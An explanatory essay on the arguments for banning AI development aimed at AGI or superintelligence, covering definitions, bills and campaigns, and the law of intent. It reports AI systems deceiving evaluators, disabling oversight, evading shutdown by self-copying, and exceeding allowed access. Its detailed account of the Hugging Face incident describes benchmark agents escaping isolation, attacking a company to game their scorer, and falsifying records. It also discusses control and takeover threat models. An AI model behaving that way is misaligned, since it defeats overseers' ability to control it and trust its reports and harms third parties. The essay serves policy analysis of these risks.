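# Arguments for and against banning AI development because it aims at artificial general intelligence

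## What AGI means and what it would mean to ban its pursuit

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or recognises faces. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) would greatly exceed human ability in nearly all cognitive domains. Several leading AI companies aim to build AGI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) lists DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as firms founded to build it. Since 2023, a growing number of scientists, campaigners and legislators have asked governments to stop some part of this work. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what a ban would cover, which is hard to settle while people use AGI and ASI to mean quite different things.

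### Rival definitions

The term AGI dates from 1997. According to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, the term contrasted AGI with "expert systems", the rule-based programs that then dominated AI research and worked only in narrow applications.

People usually explain AGI as "human-level AI." Aguirre, a physicist who also runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, thinks this is a poor description because people differ enormously at any given kind of mental work, so there is no single human level to reach. Ability also has many dimensions, and a machine can be far better than people at arithmetic while still being worse at abstract reasoning. The whole transition could therefore happen without anyone being able to identify a day when AI "reached human level."

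Aguirre looks instead at three properties: autonomy (how far a system acts without supervision), generality (how wide a range of tasks it can handle, including new ones) and intelligence (how competent it is at them). He worries about the combination. A superhuman Go program lacks generality, and a chatbot that needs constant oversight lacks autonomy. "Full" AGI in his scheme has all three properties and performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. He concedes that this is a very high threshold, which a large group of experts meets collectively but no single person does. He places "expert-competitive" and "human-competitive" systems below it. In March 2025 he put OpenAI's o1 in the human-competitive grade, thought that its successor o3 might be expert-competitive in mathematics and programming, and had no example of full AGI.

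*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a lower bar, defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its more than thirty contributors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the sceptic Gary Marcus. To try to measure how far AI is from that bar, the paper uses ten domains derived from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists based on more than a century of testing people. Each domain is worth 10%, and a score of 100% is AGI. Graders work by hand from descriptions of tasks, many of which are simple for a person.

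| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

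The total is a plain sum, so strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) presses the same objection: in people, general intelligence means adequate performance everywhere, and an extreme deficit in one faculty usually impairs the whole person. The proposed remedy is to vary the exponent $p$ with which one averages the domains. In the standard form of such an average, with each domain score $s_i$ running from 0 to 1,

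$$AGI_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary mean, which gives GPT-5 a score of 57%. Smaller exponents penalise weak domains more. At $p = 0.5$, GPT-5's score from the table's figures is about 49%, and as $p$ approaches 0 it falls to zero because GPT-5 scored zero in one domain, memory storage. The same model with the same test results can therefore appear more than halfway to AGI or very far from it, depending on $p$.

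The averaging is one of several loose parts of the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists other choices that the psychological theory leaves to whoever runs the test, such as how to adapt tests made for humans, how to weight the domains and what memory aids to allow. The definition also leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs only when someone prompts it. These gaps would cause more trouble for a court applying a ban than for a researcher charting progress.

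OpenAI and Microsoft have also defined AGI in commercial terms, as AI able to generate $100 billion in profit (Aguirre says revenue), according to a report cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, who object that the iPhone earned billions without being generally intelligent.

Definitions of superintelligence also vary. Hendrycks and colleagues follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining it as greatly exceeding human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) counts only economically relevant domains and notes that no definition is generally agreed on. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release for the Future of Life Institute, uses the term for AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". This is arguably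 easier to satisfy than the definition of full AGI in the essay by Aguirre, the institute's director, because it requires most tasks rather than essentially all. A system could therefore meet the press release's definition of superintelligence without meeting Aguirre's definition of full AGI.

The difference has started to matter in practice. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Eleven months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had thought a score of 100% unlikely within a year. These statements need not conflict. The 2025 table stops at GPT-5, and Brockman's remark does not show that Astra can do essentially all expert mental work unsupervised, as Aguirre would require. But frontier models, the most capable general-purpose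 models of their time, are now good enough that whether one of them is already AGI depends on the definition.

### What a government could restrict, and how strongly

A government could forbid research, funding or engineering whose stated or evident purpose is to build AGI, whether or not the project ever succeeds. It could instead forbid the finished system, whatever its makers intended. It could also restrict what developers need along the way, such as very large amounts of computing power or AI that automates AI research. Or it could leave the technology legal and regulate its uses, as California did in 2025 with a law that requires chatbots to remind minors that the chatbot isn't real. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* describes several state measures, including this one.

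A ban could target the pursuit of AGI or the finished system, and either can exist without the other. A laboratory can pursue AGI for years without building it, and a company could build it without aiming to. Aguirre points out that GPT-4's trainers taught it only to generate text, but it developed many abilities that they had neither predicted nor intended. A rule against pursuing AGI would miss a company that built it by accident. A rule against the finished system would cover that company, but only after the system existed.

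Restrictions also differ in strength. A permanent ban has no end, a moratorium lasts until stated conditions are met, and a licence lets a developer go ahead once a regulator has approved the particular project. A single bill can combine all three. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily halt advanced models and require government authorisation afterwards, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

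### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The modern campaign began with a much smaller request. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for laboratories to use the time to write shared safety protocols with outside experts. If the companies did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. It also said that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. More than 30,000 people signed, but the laboratories went on training.

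The letter's limit depended on a model's capability relative to GPT-4, not on the developer's aims. A firm with no interest in AGI would have had to stop if its next model was going to outperform GPT-4, while a firm devoted solely to AGI could have continued with smaller models.

Two months later, as Roussel and colleagues recount, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it. The statement proposed no policy, but campaigners for a ban have relied on those signatures ever since. Aguirre's essay of March 2025 argued that governments should "close the gates" to both AGI and superintelligence through limits on computing, strict liability for the most dangerous systems and tiered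 regulation.

The Statement on Superintelligence, again from the Future of Life Institute, followed on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. The Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures in the first weeks and later more than 134,000. The range of signatories drew as much comment as their number. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who did much of the founding work on today's neural networks, signed alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

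The institute published a poll of Americans at the same time. Hardin reports that 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 64% figure is better to use, because Tegmark's seems to count everyone who did not back the status quo as an opponent of the race.

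Signatories do not all agree on what they signed. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, called the Statement "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That would make it close to a licensing scheme. But the Statement's conditions are scientific consensus and public consent, which a company cannot produce by itself the way it can apply for a licence, so "moratorium" is probably the fairer word. Sanders dropped these conditions in September 2026 when he called for a permanent ban. Axios describes him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. That month Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and Britain, and Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another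 warning shot.

By then most campaigners were saying "superintelligence" where they might once have said "AGI". One likely reason is that the narrower term excludes most of the industry's work. Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies legislators for a ban. Its *Campaign Statement* says "Many AI systems are benign. Superintelligent AI is not", and the Statement's supporters say they want AI tools for medicine and energy. A politician can back that position without seeming to oppose technology.

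The other reason (this is an inference) is that AGI has become awkward to prohibit. If Brockman is right about Astra, a ban on AGI would outlaw something that OpenAI has already released. Miotti avoids the problem by describing what he fears, which is AI systems that can "outsmart and overpower humans", in the wording of the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*. Press reports do not always keep this distinction. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) presented the Statement as a call to suspend AGI, which it described as AI that performs many tasks better than humans, though plenty of existing software fits that description.

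The narrower term has a drawback for the campaigners, because the companies mostly say they are building AGI, and a ban on superintelligence leaves them free to do so if they can stop there. It is doubtful that they can. Hendrycks and colleagues use "recursive AI" to mean a system that carries out the whole cycle of AI research without people and produces markedly better successors. They think it could lead to superintelligence and might arrive before or after AGI. If AGI leads to recursive AI, a government that wants to prevent superintelligence also has to care about the pursuit of AGI.

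### Four cases

Any rule has to permit some projects and forbid others, and a few concrete examples make it easier to see where a proposed test goes wrong.

GPT-6 Astra represents the leading general-purpose agents, which take actions for a user as well as answer questions. OpenAI's charter names AGI as the company's goal, and OpenAI's president thinks Astra may qualify. Most advocates of a ban would want it to cover Astra or its next few successors, so a test for AGI that excluded all of them would fail by the advocates' own standard.

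Another example is a retailer's customer-service chatbot, which arranges refunds, changes delivery dates and passes difficult complaints to staff. It writes fluently enough that some customers take it for a person. The retailer isn't pursuing AGI, but the chatbot may well run on a general-purpose model rented from a company that is, so it matters whether a rule applies to the chatbot or to the underlying model.

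DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Aguirre lists it as narrow AI, and it is the kind of scientific tool that campaigners say they want to keep. It cannot hold a conversation, but like a chatbot it is a neural network whose internal numbers are inscrutable, and DeepMind's stated mission is "to solve intelligence".

In the last case, which is imaginary, a dozen researchers start a company to build AGI. They keep this aim secret, advertise scheduling software on their website, and rent a modest amount of computing power. They have not yet built a system that anyone would call general. If pursuing AGI is wrong in itself, this company is as guilty as OpenAI, but if the danger lies in what a system can do, the company has not yet built anything to ban.

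## The case for prohibiting the pursuit of AGI

People who want to prohibit the pursuit of AGI would rather stop such a start-up now than wait for it to succeed. They put their case in various ways, but it comes down to four steps:

1. Several developers are trying to build AI that is more capable than people.
2. Nobody can yet show that people would stay in control of it.
3. If people lost control, they might never get it back.
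4. So the law has to act on the attempt, because acting on the finished system could be too late.

The first premise is hard to dispute because the developers state it publicly. In a June 2026 essay for the magazine Persuasion, Miotti quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling the company "before anything else … a superintelligence research company". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes AI that could work alone on a task for days or weeks, run as millions of copies and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

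The argument depends most on its second premise. If a developer could show that its system would stay under control, there would be little risk of irreversible failure and much less reason to act early. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, defends a weak version of the premise, that people should not build AGI until they are far more confident that it is safe. This is enough to support a moratorium, but a permanent ban requires the strong version, that nobody could ever control a superintelligence.

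### Whether people could stay in control

In *Keep the Future Human*'s chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre argues that nobody has a method, even in theory, for making an AI reliably care about what people care about. Developers can train a system to say the right things, but it may still not care, just as a psychopath can know how to behave without caring. Aguirre also argues that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to gather resources, increase its abilities and avoid being shut down. He compares this to companies that set out to make a profit and end up seeking political power because it helps them profit.

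Superintelligence would add a gap in speed and complexity between AI and the people overseeing it. Aguirre asks the reader to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes a similar example from Aguirre's later paper *Control Inversion*. In it, a slow chief executive loses control because well-meaning staff gradually route decisions around them to avoid delays. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has no obvious interest in agreeing, but he found the analogy "quite persuasive" and thought arguments like Aguirre's were getting harder to rebut.

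Aguirre also appeals to Ashby's law of requisite variety, roughly the principle that a controller needs as many controls as the system has ways to vary. He concludes that a person in charge of a superintelligence would be like a fern in charge of General Motors. This seems a better argument that people couldn't steer everything a system does than that they couldn't keep it within a few limits. Shareholders can't follow a large company's daily business, but they can vote to wind it up, though they have courts to enforce the vote and a superintelligence might be able to ignore a court. Aguirre himself claims only that the impossibility of control "approaches" a mathematical fact. He has some hope for systems built by entirely different methods, with formal proofs that, for example, a person can shut them down. His argument is therefore much stronger against superintelligence built by current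 methods than against superintelligence as such.

Obedience might not be enough either. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer sets aside whether a superintelligence would want to follow instructions and argues that people would struggle to give it sensible ones.

All of this is theory, since there is no superintelligence to measure. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues ran into this problem in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), while testing a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a safety argument well enough to act on it. Their test cases included *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would cause human extinction. Barrett and colleagues note that a safety argument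 can be based on direct measurements of the system when uncertainty is low, but when uncertainty is very high, there may be only structural and theoretical arguments to support it.

The case for a prohibition does not require the book's certainty, though. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many experts put the chance of AI causing extinction at around 10%. A government would not normally license a power station with that level of risk. The paper proposes an agreement that could postpone superintelligence for decades.

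### Evidence from existing systems

By March 2025, according to Aguirre, AI systems in tests had deceived their evaluators, tried to disable oversight and evaded retraining or shutdown, in some cases by copying themselves elsewhere. Aguirre says they did this "in appropriate circumstances", and a test can show that a behaviour is possible without showing that it is common. In October 2025 Clark wrote in *Import AI 431* that signs of situational awareness (a system's apparent grasp of its own circumstances) were a symptom of something people could neither fully explain nor predict.

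Campaigners also cite evidence that has little to do with losing control of AI. In the Persuasion essay, Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. If that is accurate, it shows that Mythos is dangerous if misused, but not that anyone had lost control of it.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is much more relevant. OpenAI was running its agents through ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and had meant to keep each agent isolated from the others. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined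 an attack on Hugging Face. Most seem to have wanted information about the program that would score their work, so they could trick it into passing them. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents active on the shared message board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in anyway.

The investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They also found that at least 20% of the agents whose records they studied showed interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% had falsified parts of them, in what appeared to be small tests. Where the agents gave reasons, they were trying to fool the automated scorer. The investigators did not find them tampering to deceive people.

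This is good evidence that a leading developer could not keep its current agents within the limits it had set, but weaker evidence that no developer could have. Roughly 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's targets may be impossible to exploit in the permitted way, which gave many agents a strong incentive to cheat. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. A reader of Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) reasonably asked why OpenAI hadn't simply unplugged the internet. Better containment might have prevented this particular attack.

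Another of Cotra's readers suggested that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, since the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and found that communicating and hiding information helped. The reader is probably right about the motive, but the explanation is not very reassuring, because it is nearly the same as Aguirre's second reason for doubt, that an agent with an ordinary goal will find power and concealment useful.

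It is harder to say what the incident implies about far more capable systems. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, says that to her it "feels like" more than half the distance from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a covert operation running inside an AI company. She worries that these agents were not trying very hard to hide from people and that later ones might. Her forecast is informed, but the investigation did not test it. The investigation's scope also did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. More capable successors could behave better if the cause was a fixable flaw in training, or worse if it was competence at pursuing goals. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR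 urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry into such questions could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the attack.

At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, according to an excerpt that readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* discussed on the forum LessWrong. This suggests that the behaviour was not inevitable, although one refusal among hundreds of participants does not make a system safe.

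### Why the law would have to act early

The third premise depends on the difference between accidents and opponents. Contamination from an industrial accident may spread, but it doesn't resist the people cleaning it up. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) contrasts this kind of damage with losing control of agents that plan strategically and have different goals from ours. Such agents would work against efforts to stop them, and if they were capable enough, people could permanently lose power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view, common among those who fear extinction, that switching on a superintelligence before anyone has worked out how to give it safe goals would be irreversible. It cites Nick Bostrom's argument that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences.

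The third premise is that if people lost control of a sufficiently capable system, they would not get the chance to study what had gone wrong. The Hugging Face agents do not support this premise. People lost control of part of that experiment, but OpenAI was afterwards able to collect the agents' messages and give outsiders more than a thousand transcripts to examine. Engineers normally learn from failures in this way.

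The incident gives some support to the fourth premise. About 95% of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not intended for production, and the damage happened during testing. A law that applied only when a company released a product would not have prevented that damage.

Aguirre also argues for acting before a system exists because a company that has spent a great deal on building one will be under enormous pressure to use it, and other people will be tempted to leak or steal it. If the system then spreads, withdrawing it becomes extremely difficult. He therefore calls it "a dangerous road" to build systems first and then decide whether they are deeply unsafe.

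But a government can act early without basing its rules on a developer's aim. It could cap the computing power used for any model or require a permit before training begins, and either rule would apply equally to a company that had never mentioned AGI. The first three premises support stopping dangerous projects before they finish, but they don't establish how to identify those projects, so someone can accept all three and still think that a developer's purpose is the wrong thing to prohibit.

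### The neighbour with the chemistry set

The philosopher Émile Torres offers an argument for people who doubt the second and third premises. In Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*, Torres describes an imaginary neighbour, Tom, who does chemistry experiments in his apartment. Tom says that his latest experiment might help to cure cancer, but that if it fails, there is a reasonable chance of an explosion that would level the apartment complex. Torres calls the police, who search the apartment, confiscate the equipment and take Tom in for questioning.

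Tom may be lying or deluded, but Torres thinks the call is justified anyway. Torres argues that you should also be alarmed by a driver who tells you there is a bomb under the car, or a man who says he has a gun and might shoot you, even if you don't believe them. The leaders of AI companies have said similar things about their own work. Altman said in 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", and Amodei said in 2017 that he could see no reason in principle why AGI couldn't destroy humanity. Torres is sceptical that it will, and is more concerned with the harm that AI companies already do to workers and through intellectual property theft, but still concludes that the companies must either show now that their systems are completely safe or stop building them.

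The case for calling the police holds up fairly well even if the warnings might be marketing. Executives might talk about extinction because a product that could end the world sounds powerful, and investors like powerful products. But suppose you are 90% sure that Tom is making it up, and that if he isn't, the chance of an explosion is one in ten. There is still a 1% chance of losing the building, and most residents would call the police over a smaller risk than that.

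However, the call justifies only an investigation. If the police found nothing but vinegar and baking soda, they would have no good reason to keep Tom's equipment, whatever he had said. A bomb threat can justify grounding a flight until someone has searched the plane, but not for good. So if the warnings are marketing, Torres's argument supports inspecting the companies, and perhaps halting their work during the inspection. A lasting prohibition would need some evidence of danger besides the warnings.

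The analogy also makes inspection look easier than it is. Police officers know how to recognise explosives, but no inspector can yet certify that an AI system more capable than people would stay under control. A halt until inspection is complete could therefore last a very long time. Torres can reply that this is the companies' problem, since they chose to build something that nobody knows how to check. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the second premise, which the analogy was supposed to make unnecessary.

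There is some reason to think the warnings are sincere. A year before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg said he had almost no idea how to deal with machines well above human level. In 2015, long before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the developers of superintelligence think it might kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Someone leaving a company has little reason to advertise its products. But sincere people can be wrong, and none of these statements shows how large the danger is.

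Another objection, from Matthew Barnett's comment on Sharpe's essay, is that developers already have good reason to be careful because extinction would kill them too, and that they press on because they estimate the risks and benefits differently from their critics. But Tom lives in the building too, and his neighbours would not normally accept that as a reason to let him decide for everyone.

### What the advocates would prohibit

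Aguirre would block AGI and superintelligence in different ways. He wants a hard prohibition on superintelligence, with limits that are as unambiguous as possible. One would cap the computation that goes into a model (initially $10^{27}$ operations), and the other would cap how fast it runs ($10^{20}$ operations per second). AGI has no equally clear boundary, so he would rely on strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if no one proves fault. This would apply to systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges.

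A developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or safe. Regulators would also require numerical guarantees of safety and control before anyone developed the most capable systems. Nobody can give such guarantees yet, so the requirement would act as a ban until somebody could. This puts the second premise into law by placing the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show control before regulators had shown any danger.

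Aguirre calls everything else "Tool AI" and would keep it. AlphaFold is clearly a tool because it is narrow. The retailer's chatbot is more general, but has limited ability and passes hard cases to staff. People could also combine several limited systems into a more powerful one, provided they could monitor how the parts worked together. Aguirre thinks tools like these could provide almost everything people want from AI, including medical and scientific advances. His boundary may be difficult to hold, and he admits that increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others. In particular, it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. GPT-6 Astra and its successors are the obvious difficulty, since the qualities that make an agent useful also move it towards his boundary.

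Part of Aguirre's case applies even if AGI can be controlled, because a controlled AGI would still threaten everyone except its owner. If one country came close to building one, its rivals would have reason to fear losing all their power, and they might sabotage the project or go to war to stop it. He can imagine AGI going well if people built it carefully, under an agreement among many parties, and kept it from becoming superintelligent, but he thinks present conditions rule this out.

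Miotti focuses on superintelligence and wants an international prohibition. Even if one scientist found a way to control superintelligence, he argues, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without using it. He therefore thinks that slowing down, as several chief executives proposed in September 2026, is not enough, and wants countries to ban superintelligence at home and deter its development everywhere else. Other AI work, including for defence, would continue. He thinks governments need to act soon, because better algorithms and chips may eventually allow groups too small to monitor to build superintelligence.

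In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne argues for a ban on grounds of state sovereignty. He writes that a nuclear weapon is an instrument that can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, while a superintelligence could do all three. In his view, a state that allowed a superintelligence to exist would be giving up control of the world's most powerful weapon to the weapon itself. He argues that Britain should therefore prohibit superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition to prohibit it globally.

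Browne also compares AI with the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, in 1945. Some of the scientists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. AI scientists have no comparable result, and many of them warn that no technical means of control is in sight. Browne's standard is more reasonable than Torres's demand for complete safety, because it asks only for a credible calculation that the risk is very small. The comparison is imperfect, since the physicists had a well-understood theory to calculate with. Still, without such a calculation for AI, nobody can call the risk negligible, though this doesn't show that the risk is large.

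From this Browne concludes that no state has an interest in anyone developing superintelligence. Aguirre makes the same point to both superpowers when he says that if humanity lost control, the American government would lose control of the United States and the Communist Party would lose control of China. But Roussel and colleagues find that whether a moratorium serves a state's interest depends on how harmful a loss of control would be. A government that expected to keep control of a superintelligence would see it as a way to increase its sovereignty, so Browne first has to persuade it of the second premise.

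## Banning by what developers say they are building

Under a claims test, a government would restrict a project because its developers say they are building AGI or making progress towards it. Nobody would have to measure the system, and the rule could apply years before the system existed. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a supporter of ControlAI's campaign proposes a similar rule for Britain. The supporter calls superintelligence the leading companies' "explicit end goal" and asks for a law "making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal", with a regulator to enforce it.

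### Three possible offences

The most developed version of the idea came in 2024 from a writer on AI risk who uses the name TsviBT. He admitted to knowing almost nothing about policy and asked what the law could forbid if there were political support for an indefinite moratorium on research that aims at machines more capable in general than humanity. He excluded chip export controls, inspections of computing clusters and safety tests for commercial products because they restrict AI activity in general, and he was asking about restricting research by its aim. He had asked between five and ten people, some of whom had worked on policies to reduce the risk from AGI, and all of them said they had never thought about the question.

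He suggested three offences:

- writing an AGI
- paying someone whose job description explicitly talks about making one
- conspiring to write one

In place of "AGI", he thought, a statute could refer to something like programs that learn, perform tasks or answer questions "in full generality".

A ban on writing an AGI would, by itself, apply only once someone had succeeded. Violations of a ban on paying for AGI work would be easy to prove from the written job description, but a company could avoid the ban by rewording that description. A ban on conspiring to build AGI would be the most useful of the three to advocates of early action, because it would cover people who have agreed to build AGI but have not yet built anything.

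TsviBT argued that a ban could discourage even researchers who could easily continue in secret. Researchers generally want to work on ideas they can publish, and they want their society to regard their work as good or at least neutral, but a ban would take both away. If the FBI believed it had a mandate to investigate attempts at AGI, that might also discourage people, even if agents had to charge them with a loosely related crime. He also thought a clear proposal could help researchers stop together if they feel trapped in a race, and could let people doing other kinds of AI research set themselves apart from those pursuing AGI.

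This is plausible for university scientists, but less so for people at companies that already keep much of their work secret and pay very well for it. It also requires researchers to share the public's disapproval. One person who replied to TsviBT mentioned the American export rules on strong encryption, which for a time made exporting it illegal without preventing it. Not all the researchers affected by those rules felt ashamed. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how an academic named Bernstein went to court because the rules stopped him from teaching or publishing Snuffle, an encryption algorithm he had written. A district court agreed that the rules restrained his speech. Cloning, one of TsviBT's own comparisons, is probably a better precedent for his argument, since many biologists shared the public's unease about it.

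### How criminal law handles intent

Courts routinely decide what a person or company was trying to do. Most serious crimes require both an act and a state of mind. Killing someone with a car, for example, is murder if the driver did it on purpose but not if it was an accident. Defendants rarely admit their state of mind in court, so prosecutors infer it from what the defendants said, wrote, bought and did.

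Courts can also punish people before the harm occurs. A person is guilty of an attempt if they intend to commit a crime and get far enough towards it. American courts generally look for a "substantial step", and English law requires something more than mere preparation. A person can usually be guilty even if the attempt could never have succeeded. For example, someone who shoots into an empty bed, believing their enemy is asleep in it, can be guilty of attempted murder. Conspiracy applies even earlier, when people agree to commit a crime, though the general federal conspiracy law in the United States also requires one of them to do something towards it, which can be as ordinary as renting a van.

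A team that tried to build AGI by a hopeless method could therefore be guilty of an attempt, and a company that had agreed on the plan and leased some computers could be guilty of conspiracy. So the fact that AGI might not exist yet, or might turn out to be impossible, is not an objection to a ban. But attempting or conspiring to do something is a crime only if the act itself is a crime. Legislators would first have to outlaw building AGI, which would require defining it. A claims test can postpone this problem by asking what the developer meant by "AGI", but not if the developer never used the word.

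TsviBT imagined a company called Let's Build A Nuclear Bomb, Inc., which hires scientists and engineers for the stated purpose of blowing up a city. He hoped that the authorities would close it well before it tried to smuggle uranium, even if the staff protested that they had only done mathematics on a whiteboard. A legal scholar and computer scientist who works on AI policy in England and Wales replied that the company's plan would be terrorism and conspiracy to murder, whatever weapon it planned to use.

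A weakness in the comparison, raised in the reply, is that the bomb company wants to kill people, which is already illegal, while OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". To prosecute OpenAI, a government would need a law that makes building AGI a crime regardless of the builder's intentions. Such laws exist for other things. For example, a collector who built a nuclear bomb to display at home would be breaking the law even if he never meant to use it. But to pass such a law for AGI, legislators would have to accept the second premise of the case for a ban, that nobody can yet show people would stay in control.

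The scholar warned TsviBT that prosecutors might struggle to prove an intention to build AGI. Intent is very important in criminal law, but in practice it has to be provable. Prosecutors often reduce a murder charge to manslaughter for a better chance of conviction, and even everyday theft and assault cases can be difficult because both crimes depend on intent. However, few disputes between companies and regulators reach a court, because the company usually backs down and negotiates. The scholar also thought that Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 had worked fairly well, because it is broad and evidence of hacking, including evidence of intent, is fairly easy to get.

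Pursuing AGI seems closer to theft than to hacking, because the act can easily have an innocent explanation. Someone who takes your coat may honestly have thought it was theirs, while people who break into a bank's computers seldom have such an excuse. Training a large general-purpose model has many innocent explanations, and TsviBT himself anticipated that developers would claim to be making a general scientific tool that was good at thinking and bad at acting. The scholar was more worried about the definition. In trials of new policies, organisations acting in good faith had understood the word "AI" so differently that they followed different rules, and more specific wording tended to exclude things by accident.

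When TsviBT asked whether any law successfully covered purely mental activity, the scholar gave weapons research as the nearest example. Thinking up a new weapon is not illegal in Britain, but sharing the research could fall under anti-terrorism law, and building a prototype without the right permits would be a crime. TsviBT said this was close to what he had been imagining. This approach is also more practical than his original list, because it allows the thinking but makes it very hard to use the results.

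### If companies stopped saying "AGI"

Companies' claims to be building artificial general intelligence are easy to find at present because companies have had no reason to hide them. A ban based on those claims would give them a reason, and if it applied only to public statements, a company could comply by removing the claims from its website.

A developer could stop announcing its aim, but hiding it would be harder. A large developer has to tell its staff what they are building, explain to investors why the company could be worth so much, and recruit people who want to do the work. Prosecutors could therefore find evidence in internal plans, job adverts and investor presentations. Some employees would probably help them. When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind software engineer publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times'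 *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The engineer, Swante Scholz, said the most likely result of the present path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity". Employees who publicly support such a bill while working in the industry might well testify against an employer that was breaking the law.

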